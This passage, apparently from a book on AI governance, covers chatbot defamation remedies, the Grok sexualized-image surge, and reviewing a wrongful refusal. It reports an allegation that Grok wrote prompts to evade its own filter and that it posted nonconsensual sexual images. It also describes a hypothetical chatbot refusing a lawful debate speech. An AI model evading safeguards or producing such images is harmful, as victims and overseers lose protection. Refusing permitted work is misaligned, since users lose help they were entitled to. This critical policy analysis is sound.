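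In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles. Later logs contain only what the filter let through, so they couldn't replace the earlier ones.

In July, the news organizations asked the court to punish OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports their claim that it deleted conversation logs and hid for two years that it had tools to search its training data and ChatGPT's output for their work. O'Brien and Noveck's (2026) Associated Press article, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*, reports that an OpenAI spokesperson called the allegations "blatantly false" and accused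 the Times of trying to invade the privacy of people unconnected to the case. Both sides have an interest in their version. Privacy is a real reason to limit who reads the logs, but it wouldn't excuse OpenAI if it misled the court about whether it could search them.

OpenAI denied breaking the preservation order or misrepresenting its ability to search. *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the sanctions could bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations. OpenAI had earlier tried to avoid handing over the full sample, but by August it was fighting to keep using the conversations as evidence. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on 2 November that the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could decide the copyright claims without a trial.

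## Acting on a complaint about a false statement

Once someone has shown what a chatbot said about them, the company has to decide how to respond. The standard procedure for a post is notice and takedown, in which someone complains about a particular item, and the service that stores it assesses the complaint and removes the item where the law requires. Removing one chatbot answer achieves very little, since the next one may repeat the claim.

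### What takedown law assumes

Section 512 of the US copyright statute protects a service from paying damages for infringing material that it stores for a user, if it removes the material promptly after a valid notice. The notice must identify the copyrighted work and give enough detail for the service to find the infringing copy. The user who posted the copy can send a counter-notice, and the service then generally restores the copy within 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues.

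The EU's Digital Services Act covers all kinds of illegal content, including defamation. Article 6 protects a host that stores information for a user, as long as the host doesn't know the content is illegal or acts quickly once it does. Article 16 requires hosts to provide an easy way to report illegal content, and a report should give the content's exact location, such as a web address.

Neither Section 512 nor Article 16 fits a chatbot's own answers. The company generates the text instead of storing it for someone else, and a complaint can't give the web address of an answer that hasn't been generated yet. Section 512 also wouldn't help a libeled person, because it covers only copyright. Article 16 does cover a copy of the answer that a user posts on Facebook.

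The closest ruling on the European law concerns AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results, which had linked two Munich publishers to scams. In LG München I (2026), a regional court held that Google could not rely on Article 6 or on the notice-and-takedown privilege for search engines, because the summaries were Google's own statements. They began with "Yes", arranged the accusations under their own headings and connected the publishers with dubious companies, a connection that appeared in none of the linked pages. The ruling is only a preliminary injunction from a court of first instance, but its reasoning should apply at least as strongly to a chatbot's answer, which usually draws even less on any particular web page.

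In the United States, Section 230 usually protects a platform from liability for a user's libelous post, even if the platform leaves it up after a complaint. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) argues that this immunity does not extend to accusations a company's AI makes up, because the company is at least partly responsible for creating them. If that is right, a complaint about a chatbot can have more legal force than a complaint about a Facebook post, even though Facebook can delete the post and the chatbot's developer has no post to delete.

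### Deleting the answer or correcting its source

Suppose the gunman and a roofer in Ohio are both named Martin Keller. The roofer has never hurt anyone, but when a customer asks a chatbot whether he is reliable, it replies that he shot five people. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026) mentions an earlier suit against Microsoft over this kind of mistake, in which AI output merged documents about two people with similar names.

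The company could delete the answer from the customer's chat history. This hardly affects anyone else, but it may destroy the roofer's best evidence, so he should get a copy first. Deleting the answer also doesn't change the one the next customer gets.

If the chatbot found the claim on a page while searching the web, the roofer can ask the page's owner to correct it. A correction removes nothing true and helps with every chatbot that reads the page. Often, though, the page contains no error. Google's summaries about the Munich publishers cited a law firm's article that warned about a different company and never mentioned the publishers. The judges observed that the publishers couldn't have sued the linked sites either, because those sites had not made the accusation.

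Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* describes a similar problem in its summary of LTL LED's suit against Google in Minnesota. LTL LED says Google's tool made up a lawsuit by the state's attorney general and cited sources that didn't support the claim. Customers canceled contracts, and LTL LED is seeking more than $100 million.

Good sources can still help by giving the model accurate information. ChatGPT once told Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third. The answer also included correct details about his family and home town. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025. By then ChatGPT had started searching the web for information about people and no longer called Holmen a murderer, but noyb argued that the false data could still be in the model. If so, the story could return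 whenever ChatGPT answers without searching. noyb therefore asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it further).

The complaint relies on the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate. Europeans can make this argument without proving damage to their reputation. But the regulation protects only human beings, so the Munich publishers could not use it.

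### Blocking a name or a claim

An output filter can block every answer that contains "Martin Keller". It is quick to set up and works reliably as long as the chatbot spells the name that way.

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answer whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) listed other names that had the same effect, including those of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, a law professor. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged David Mayer by mistake. Hood's name was probably blocked because he had threatened to sue in 2023, after ChatGPT falsely claimed he had gone to prison for bribery. He had in fact reported the bribery, and the block also stopped ChatGPT from saying so.

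Blocking the roofer's name would also stop students from asking about the massacre and remove every other Martin Keller from the chatbot's answers. But the chatbot could still accuse "M. Keller" or "the owner of Keller Roofing". An earlier noyb complaint, from April 2024, involved a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could block data about him, but couldn't block the wrong date without affecting everything else about him.

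A more precise filter would use a second model to check each answer and block it only if it accuses the roofer of murder. That model would need to tell the two Kellers apart, let through a news report that a chatbot had libeled the roofer, and catch an answer that only implies his guilt, such as by asking why he is still free.

The case of Sergii Grybniak, who sold crypto tokens, is harder still. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused him of fraud, but the court ruled against him only for selling the tokens without registering them. He then settled without admitting the allegations. He is suing Google and X over AI outputs stating that a federal court had found him liable for securities fraud. A filter that blocked his name near the word "fraud" would also block the true statement that the SEC accused him of it, while one that blocked only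 the exact false sentence would miss paraphrases such as "a judge found that he deceived investors".

Filters also work poorly when the model keeps generating new made-up accusations. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over 22 outputs dated 14 August to 17 October 2025. The judge lists them in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Delaware Superior Court, 2026). Four allegedly place him at the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Others attribute to him a conviction for violating a restraining order, a 2001 assault conviction and a guilty plea after shooting a man in the leg. A filter that perfectly blocked the riot claim would still have let through 18 of the outputs.

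These are allegations. *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit* (Brittain, 2025) reports Google's reply that Starbuck deliberately misused its tools to make them hallucinate. Google doesn't claim that the outputs are true.

### Changing the weights

Two families of methods try to remove a claim from the model itself. Machine unlearning aims to make a model behave as if it had never trained on certain text. The surest way is to train it again without that text, but this is extremely expensive for a large model. Cheaper methods train the existing model a little further, often by minimizing something like

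$$L(\theta)=-L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{keep}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and each $L$ on the right measures how badly the model predicts a set of text. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the model to get worse at predicting the text it should forget, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly training preserves its performance on everything else.

Probably no page in the training data accused the roofer, and the model combined his details with the gunman's, so there may be no learned accusation for the developer to remove. The developer could make the model forget the gunman, but that would remove accurate history. It could also train the model against the false answer, but this may mostly teach it to avoid that wording.

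Even when there is a text to forget, unlearning may not last. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compressed unlearned models by storing their weights less precisely, a common way to make models cheaper to run. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's usefulness, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After compression to four bits per weight, they retained 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so slightly that rounding mostly undid it. A company could therefore remove the accusation against the roofer, then compress the model to save money and bring the accusation back without anyone noticing.

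Model editing replaces a fact instead of removing it, which suits the roofer better. The best-known version comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). Inside the model, a list of numbers $k$ represents the roofer, and one of the model's matrices, $W$, turns it into another list, $Wk$, which carries what the model associates with him. If $v$ is the output that would lead to a correct answer, the simplest edit is

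$$W' = W+\frac{(v-Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$, so the model now describes the roofer correctly. But the edit also affects anyone whose numbers resemble his. If the gunman's list is $q$, his output changes by the same correction times $k^{\top}q/k^{\top}k$. When that fraction is 0.9, the gunman receives 90% of the roofer's correction, and the model may start describing him as a harmless tradesman. The published method adjusts for the inputs the matrix usually receives, which limits the damage to unrelated people but can't fully separate two people whose lists are similar.

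An edit may also be too narrow. A model that has learned the right answer to "What was Martin Keller the roofer convicted of?" might still name him when someone asks whether any local tradesmen have killed people.

Early tests overstated how well editing works. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time under realistic conditions, compared with the 96.8% reported in earlier work. The results differed mainly because earlier tests gave the model the correct answer's preceding words at each step, so it had to supply only the next one. The methods also failed drastically after 1,000 successive edits. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could easily receive that many justified complaints.

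A developer would probably do better to train the model to be more cautious about serious accusations in general, so that, for example, it doesn't accuse a private person of a crime unless it has retrieved a source. This would make the model less useful to someone researching an old trial, but it would also protect people who don't yet know that a chatbot is libeling them.

### Withdrawing the product

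In autumn 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's model Gemma had invented a rape accusation against her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, and said it had never intended consumers to ask Gemma factual questions. The removal stopped Gemma from repeating the accusation on that site, but it also ended every other use of Gemma there. Developers could still use the model through Google's API, and many already had their own copies.

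Few companies would withdraw a product over one roofer's complaint. He would have to persuade the company or a judge, and either would be easier to persuade if he had complained earlier.

### What a complaint changes in court

*Walters v. OpenAI* was the first major American test. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) reports that the journalist Frederick Riehl tried several times to get ChatGPT to summarize a real complaint in a gun-rights case before it produced a fictitious one accusing Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Its first ground, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025), was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact.

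Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies* adds that the court relied on OpenAI's warnings about errors and found no negligence, after an expert testified that OpenAI led the industry in reducing them. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, reads the ruling as implying that efforts to reduce errors always rule out actual malice. Public figures who sue for defamation must prove actual malice, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

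Neither argument is very convincing as a general rule. Volokh points out that a newspaper can't escape a libel suit by adding that its accusation might be inaccurate. And a company can work hard to reduce errors in general while ignoring a specific one that somebody has reported. Volokh predicted in 2024 that a company could be liable if its model repeats a falsehood after the person concerned has reported it and the company has taken no reasonable steps in response.

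Starbuck's case will test that prediction. He first complained publicly about Google's chatbot Bard in December 2023. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* quotes a Google spokesperson as saying that his claims mostly concern Bard errors "that we addressed in 2023". But all 22 outputs at issue are from 2025, after Google's legal department had received two written complaints from him, on 31 July and 12 August.

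On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. She accepted that the complaints to the legal department could support a finding of actual malice. The ruling carries limited weight because a Delaware plaintiff only has to describe a conceivable claim at this stage. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) notes that federal courts require more. Adams had not seen the two letters and didn't know which falsehoods they named, if any. Starbuck still has to prove that the particular people responsible for the outputs knew about the problem, and a letter to the legal department doesn't prove that by itself.

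The judge also allowed Starbuck to use output from Google's AI as evidence against the company. The output supposedly included claims that the AI was engineered to harm people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) highlights the first claim as a "sensational" theory of actual malice, taking the word "sensational" from the ruling. Adams was only asking whether the AI's claims could be true. They are almost worthless as evidence, because a model that invents criminal records can just as easily invent a number of users. Google's logs would be far better evidence.

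Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem, and this objection deserves a better answer than it got. Adams replied that no binding precedent required such an explanation in a complaint. That is fair, but the question will presumably return if the case reaches trial. A jury may judge Google's inaction differently if it believes the only available fix was a name block than if it believes a modest change in training would have worked.

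Starbuck also sued Meta in April 2025. He dropped the suit in August, according to Bloomberg Law. Brittain reports that the two sides settled and that Starbuck went on to advise Meta on AI bias.

German courts can order a company to stop making a false statement without finding the company at fault. In LG Hamburg (2025), the campaign group Campact obtained an injunction against xAI because Grok had written on X that a large share of Campact's money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, and xAI offered the court no evidence to the contrary. The judges held xAI responsible as operator of Grok's account. They added that readers would give Grok's posts particular weight because Grok describes its statements as based on facts. Each violation of the injunction can cost xAI up to €250,000.

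The scope of the Hamburg order is less clear. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that xAI must ensure its AI no longer makes the claim. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* describes a narrower ban on spreading it through the @grok account, and the order itself refers to one post from 6 August 2025. German courts can apply such bans to statements that are the same in substance, so rewording the claim probably wouldn't help xAI much. It is harder to tell whether the order covers an answer in a private chat, and Campact might never find out about one.

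The Munich court dealt more directly with wording that changes. The publishers had recorded two different summaries, on 20 and 26 January 2026, that both linked them to scams. They sent Google a lawyer's letter on 2 February and also emailed it. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints at that address and directed them to an online form, which they used. On 10 February the summary was still much the same, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

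The text later improved and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. Google argued that this removed any risk of repetition. The judges disagreed, since Google had not promised to pay a penalty for repeating the claims and couldn't rule out that its algorithms would produce them again. They left open whether Google should have to check a summary only after someone complains, because the publishers had complained and Google could have compared its text with the linked pages without contacting anyone.

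### What a company should do with a notice

A notice can't remove the accusation from the weights, but it still helps the roofer. After he complains, the company can no longer plausibly say it had no way of knowing about the error. It also has a reason to check and, under the Munich court's approach, a duty to do so. He should complain before he sues, describe the accusation and not just one sentence, and explain how he differs from the gunman. He should also keep proof of who received the notice.

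The serious danger is that people will send notices about true statements. A politician who took bribes could tell a chatbot company that the story is false, and the company might block his name rather than investigate. Under Section 512, the person who posted the material can object and have it restored. When a chatbot's answer is blocked, there is no poster to object, so the company has to look for evidence on both sides itself. It should require some support for the complaint and tell users when it has blocked an answer because of one.

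A notice also lets the company test for a specific accusation. It could write 30 questions that might bring up the accusation, some about the roofer by name and others about local tradesmen or the massacre, and ask each one 100 times. If none of the 3,000 answers accuses him, the average rate of accusation across those questions is probably below 0.1%. The test should also include questions the chatbot must still answer correctly, such as who committed the massacre, because blocking the roofer's name would be enough to pass the first part.

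The company would have to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the filter or the search system. Google could have given the Munich judges results like these instead of pointing to one improved summary. The results would have been much better evidence that the accusation had stopped appearing, although in Germany Google would normally still have had to promise to pay if it came back.

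## Removing generated images and restricting the image tool

In January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok posted hundreds of thousands of sexual images of real people on X. Such images seem easier to stop than a chatbot's libel of one roofer, which can appear in almost any wording. Hardly anyone defends making the images without consent, a victim can recognize herself, and the company can switch off the feature that produces them.

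### The surge on X

Regulators had some warning about Grok's image tool. xAI gave it a "spicy" mode in August 2025, and ConsumerAffairs' *Consumer advocates demand probe into xAI's Grok Imagine platform* reports that a coalition of consumer and privacy groups then asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and every state attorney general to investigate the tool for enabling fake nudes.

Grok also has a public account on X, where users can ask it to alter a photo. On 31 December, Elon Musk, whose company xAI owned X, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Users then asked Grok to undress women and children in real photos, and it posted the results publicly. It posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*,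 a *New York Times* investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026).

X first treated this as an ordinary moderation problem. A spokesperson quoted by TechSpot (2026) said that the company removes illegal content and suspends accounts, and that anyone who prompts Grok to make such content will face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quotes a post from Grok's account saying that "we" were urgently fixing "lapses in safeguards". The chatbot may well have written that post, so it is weak evidence of what xAI's engineers were doing.

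On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to some paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that people without a subscription could still edit images. On 14 January, X said Grok's account would no longer make images of real people in revealing clothing, such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

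### How many images there were

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse, made the other widely quoted estimate. A third group, AI Forensics, used a broader category in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

| Who counted | What they examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The *New York Times* | 525,000 images from 1–7 January, sorted by two AI models, with some checked by hand | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million in nine days |
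| CCDH | A random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images, sorted with AI assistance | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million in eleven days |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | 53% |

The first two estimates differ mainly because CCDH also counted images of men and children. Its estimate for women alone was almost two million, according to The Independent, close to the *Times* figure, which the *Times* called conservative. Chance can't explain the gap. CCDH counted 12,995 sexualized images in its sample, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and the margin of error for a random sample that large is about 0.7 percentage points, or some 30,000 images.

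The estimate for children is much less precise. CCDH found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample, which scales up to about 23,000. Even if CCDH classified all 101 correctly, sampling error gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

Neither total is a count of illegal images. CCDH's definition included images of anyone in underwear or swimwear, and nobody could check millions of images for consent. Musk's bikini picture would probably count, although he posted it himself. Musk later wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. Even if that is true, it doesn't contradict CCDH, because a sexualized image of a child need not show nudity. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) overstates the evidence when she writes of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, because that figure is an estimate of sexualized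 images, not a minimum number of illegal ones.

### The investigations and the states' lawsuits

In late January, the European Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act. Articles 34 and 35 require very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services and take reasonable measures against them. According to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026), the Commission is also examining whether X sent it a risk assessment of Grok's functions before launching them, as Article 42 would require. Compliance with these articles does not depend on how quickly X deleted a particular picture.

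Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". If a platform can leave its own image generator out of the assessment, the duty to assess risks achieves very little, so the Commission's decision on what X had to include may matter more than any fine. The investigation was still open in early December. The Commission can impose interim measures in the meantime, according to The Paypers' *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*.

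X also faces a European investigation under data protection law. In Britain, the media regulator Ofcom has treated Grok as a system that its operator must design safely under the Online Safety Act, according to Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction*. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok.

On 23 November 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX and SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), the SpaceX-owned company that makes Grok. They sued under consumer protection law, which lets them try to prove that the companies misled the public about their safeguards without litigating every image. Virginia is seeking up to $2,500 for each willful violation. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI*, reports Virginia's claim that Grok's published instructions included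 a direction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "girl" don't necessarily mean a minor.

FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026) describes other allegations. X's revenue from in-app purchases on mobile allegedly rose 18% in a single day after it put image editing behind a paywall. Shortly before the suit, a state investigator reportedly found that Grok would still sexualize ordinary photos without asking about consent. When its filter blocked a request, Grok allegedly identified the words that had triggered the filter and wrote prompts that would get past it.

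SpaceXSI replied that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it reports offenders to the police. Virginia says more than 90% of xAI's 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation in late 2025 were initially useless to the police because they left out basic information about the user. No court has yet tested these claims.

### What a 48-hour deadline can do

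The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, is the main American law for removing these images. It gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for people to report intimate images published without their consent, including realistic ones made with AI. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty. Unlike the copyright procedure, the Act does not let the person who posted the image file a counter-notice to get it restored.

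The duty began four months after the January surge, and it would not have applied to many of the images anyway. The Act covers nudity, sexual acts and sexual fluids on someone's body, but generally not a picture of a clothed woman edited to show her in a bikini.

Suppose a tool posts 1,000 images an hour that fall within the Act. If the first victim reports her image immediately and the platform takes the full 48 hours to remove it, the tool will have posted 48,000 images by then. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* calculates a rate of 190 sexualized images a minute from CCDH's total. At that rate, there would be about 547,000 images after 48 hours, though many of them would be outside the Act.

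Most victims take longer to notice, and some never find out. Let $\lambda$ be the number of images posted per hour, $q$ the share that somebody reports, and $d$ the hours between posting and removal. Once $t$ hours have passed, with $t$ greater than $d$, the number still online is

$$N(t)=\lambda\left[(1-q)\,t+q\,d\right]$$

The first term is the number of images nobody reports, which keeps growing. The second is the number of reported images still waiting for removal, which stays constant. The table below shows the total after eleven days, assuming that victims who report an image do so after 24 hours.

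| Response | Images still online |
|---|---|
| 30% reported, removal within 48 hours of the report | 206,400 |
| 30% reported, removal within one hour of the report | 192,300 |
| 60% reported, removal within 48 hours of the report | 148,800 |
| 30% reported, removal within 48 hours, and a filter that stops 90% of the images from the start | 20,640 |

Removing images 48 times faster after a report barely changes the total, because it doesn't affect the 70% of images that go unreported. Doubling the share of images that get reported helps more, but the filter helps far more than either.

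The filter does this well only if it is there from the start. If the company switches it on after nine days, the filter removes none of the 216,000 images that already exist. A woman whose colleagues have seen a fake nude of her needs someone to take that picture down, even if the tool refuses to make another. She also knows whether she consented, which the software usually can't determine. And X would still need a removal system if Grok made no more images, because the trade in such images on X goes well beyond Grok, as Marsh points out in *Sexualized images on X*.

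Removal can also be slow when nobody disputes the harm. According to Virginia's complaint, nearly 30% of the sexualized images of children found by CCDH were still public a week or more later. It isn't clear whether anyone had reported each image to X, so the delay could reflect either the problem with waiting for reports or X's failure to act on them.

### The EU's ban on the tools

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force in July, amended the AI Act, which has banned some of these tools since 2 December 2026. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026), nobody may sell or use an AI system that generates realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. A separate prohibition covers child sexual abuse material.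 Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

In practice, the ban covers AI systems intended to produce such pictures, systems sold without reasonable safeguards against producing them, and people who deliberately use AI to make them. It does not cover every general image model that could be made to produce one. An official at Luxembourg's data protection authority said it was "not a strict prohibition" (Soares, 2026, *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*). A company like xAI can therefore keep offering an image editor if its safeguards are good enough.

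Regulators must decide how good the safeguards have to be. A filter that stops 99.9% of attempts would still let through 10,000 images in ten million attempts. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that developers who take proper precautions, especially open-source ones, should not be liable when somebody defeats them. That is fair if the developer keeps repairing the safeguards it still controls. A company that learns its chatbot is writing prompts to evade the filter should be held responsible if it doesn't fix the problem soon.

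The ban may also miss many of the pictures that led to it. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* mentions a fake image of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini. A bikini covers the intimate parts, so under the wording above such an image is probably lawful unless it also shows sexually explicit activity. What people consider a violation also differs between cultures. Soares says critics cite AI images of Muslim women without their hijabs. These pictures aren't sexual, but some of the women may experience them as a serious violation.

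On the first day of the EU ban, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a Politico report relayed by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators they needed. The Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). App stores and search engines are sensible places to start, since a small undressing site may have no office or assets in Europe.

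Some critics think the EU should have enforced its existing law instead. Vergnolle asks whether adding provisions is the best way forward, and EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) objects that lawmakers rushed the ban through the wrong process. Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the members of the European Parliament behind the ban, says in Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) that the Commission had lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem. He is right about the tools in at least one respect. The Digital Services Act helps only when someone shares an image on an online platform, as Seck and Maier explain in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (2026), so it doesn't help with an image that a user makes in Grok's own app and keeps on a phone.

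### Whether content and capability have merged

Just Security makes the strongest general case for restricting the tool. Platform law has traditionally assumed that platforms provide capabilities, such as hosting and search, while users provide the content. Content rules call for removing or labeling posts, and capability rules limit what the system can do. When X built Grok into its network, the platform itself began making the illegal pictures. Deleting them and suspending the users leaves the system able to make more, and every new picture adds to the work of moderation. Just Security concludes that the distinction between content and capability no longer holds and that regulators should treat the ability to make such images on a trivial request as a product defect.

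This is right about responsibility. X can't call itself a neutral host of a picture that its owner's model generated and its chatbot account posted. The user who chose the victim and asked for the picture shares the blame, but a company that makes such pictures for anyone who asks can't put all the blame on the user.

An image tool that can put a woman in a swimsuit for a stranger can do the same for a retailer when she has agreed to it. The two pictures may be identical, and only her consent makes the retailer's acceptable. The EU ban also depends on consent, so it has to define it. A regulator can restrict what the tool is able to do, but it still has to decide which pictures it is trying to prevent.

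Just Security is most persuasive on geographic blocking. X responded to the complaints partly by blocking certain prompts in some countries. This reduces the number of pictures made in those countries, but someone elsewhere can still undress a British woman in a photo, and her neighbors can see the result within minutes. Users can also hide their location with a VPN, which routes their traffic through another country. Applying the restriction everywhere makes much more sense for these images, because the person making the picture can be in a different country from the victim.

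### Lawful images and contested values

Restricting the tool also blocks lawful images. X's rule of 14 January stopped Grok's account from putting any real person in a bikini, including a user who wanted to see herself in a new swimsuit. It would also have blocked Musk's own picture, and it would block a cartoonist's image mocking a politician's beach holiday. The filter can't verify consent, so it must either infer it from the request and the photo or block every such request.

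It seems acceptable to refuse all requests for nude and sexual images of real people by default. The retailer loses some convenience but can hire a photographer, while a victim may never get a fake nude out of circulation. A company that wants to allow images of consenting adults can build a way for them to prove their consent, which EU law requires in any case. The decision is harder for bikini images, because the harm varies more and lawful uses are more common. It would be reasonable to refuse when a user uploads a stranger's photo and asks for less clothing, but to allow ordinary swimwear for people who have verified that the photo is of them.

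The other objection concerns how far the argument extends. Just Security itself says regulators moved quickly on Grok because nearly everyone already agreed that child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images are harmful. It then suggests that other capabilities, such as writing malware, giving instructions for dangerous substances and producing targeted disinformation, could face similar scrutiny. The first two are fairly similar to the Grok case, at least for the worst requests. Disinformation is much less similar, because officials must decide which political claims are false before they can restrict it.

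Our rule against praising mass murderers is hard to apply to an image tool. A mural in the Kansas State Capitol shows John Brown as a giant with a Bible in one hand and a rifle in the other, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it glorifies him. A filter that blocked every heroic picture of a killer would block anything like this mural. No one could settle whether to allow such a picture by giving consent, as a woman can with a picture of herself.

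Worldwide restrictions would make such mistakes worse. If a government forbids unflattering pictures of its president, a block limited to that country at least leaves people elsewhere free to make them. Just Security's reasons for a global rule are good when a picture wrongs an identifiable person wherever it appears, but applying the same rule to political images would let the most restrictive government decide what the tool draws for everyone.

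Vergnolle asks what anyone can expect of regulators on contested content if they fail on child abuse images, where the illegality is clearest. That concern is a good reason for the Commission to finish its investigation of X. But a win would show only that the Commission can make a company restrict images that the law already forbids. The Commission would still need separate reasons to tell companies which opinions their models should avoid.

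## Reviewing one answer and changing the rule behind it

Meta's moderators once removed an image of Joseph Goebbels with a quotation from him, under the same policy that covers our photograph of the gunman. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta funds to decide disputed cases, ruled that Meta should allow the post. Yang and Crosier Samuel describe the case in a summary of a Harvard class on AI safety and report that the students debated it at length and split almost evenly. Meta could still carry out the ruling by restoring one post.

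A ruling that a chatbot wrongly refused a request helps other users only once somebody uses it to change how the model answers future requests.

In a hypothetical case, Nora has to argue in a school debate that abortion should be illegal, and she asks a chatbot for a three-minute speech. It declines because the subject is sensitive, and offers a balanced summary instead. Her opponent asks for a speech in favor of legal abortion and gets one. Nora complains, and a reviewer at the chatbot's company agrees with her.

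### Stating the fault

The reviewer first has to decide what went wrong. If the fault is unequal treatment, the company could fix it by refusing both students, but then neither would get help. If the fault is that the model won't write one-sided arguments at all, the company also has to consider the campaign manager who wants 10,000 different comments to post under false names.

Writing both speeches seems better than refusing both. Legislatures debate what abortion law should be, and Nora could find the main arguments in a library. So the reviewer records that the model argues for one lawful position on abortion but refuses to argue for the opposite one. The company should check how often this happens before it changes anything.

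### Choosing comparable cases

A correction based only on Nora's request might fix the model's answer to that request and little else. So the reviewer collects similar requests, including some that the model should handle differently.

| Request | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| A speech for making abortion illegal | Write it |
| A speech for keeping abortion legal | Write it equally well |
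| A speech for either side with made-up medical statistics | Write it without them and explain why |
| Advice for a pregnant user who can't decide | Inform her without pushing her either way |
| A speech that justifies murdering an abortion doctor | Refuse |

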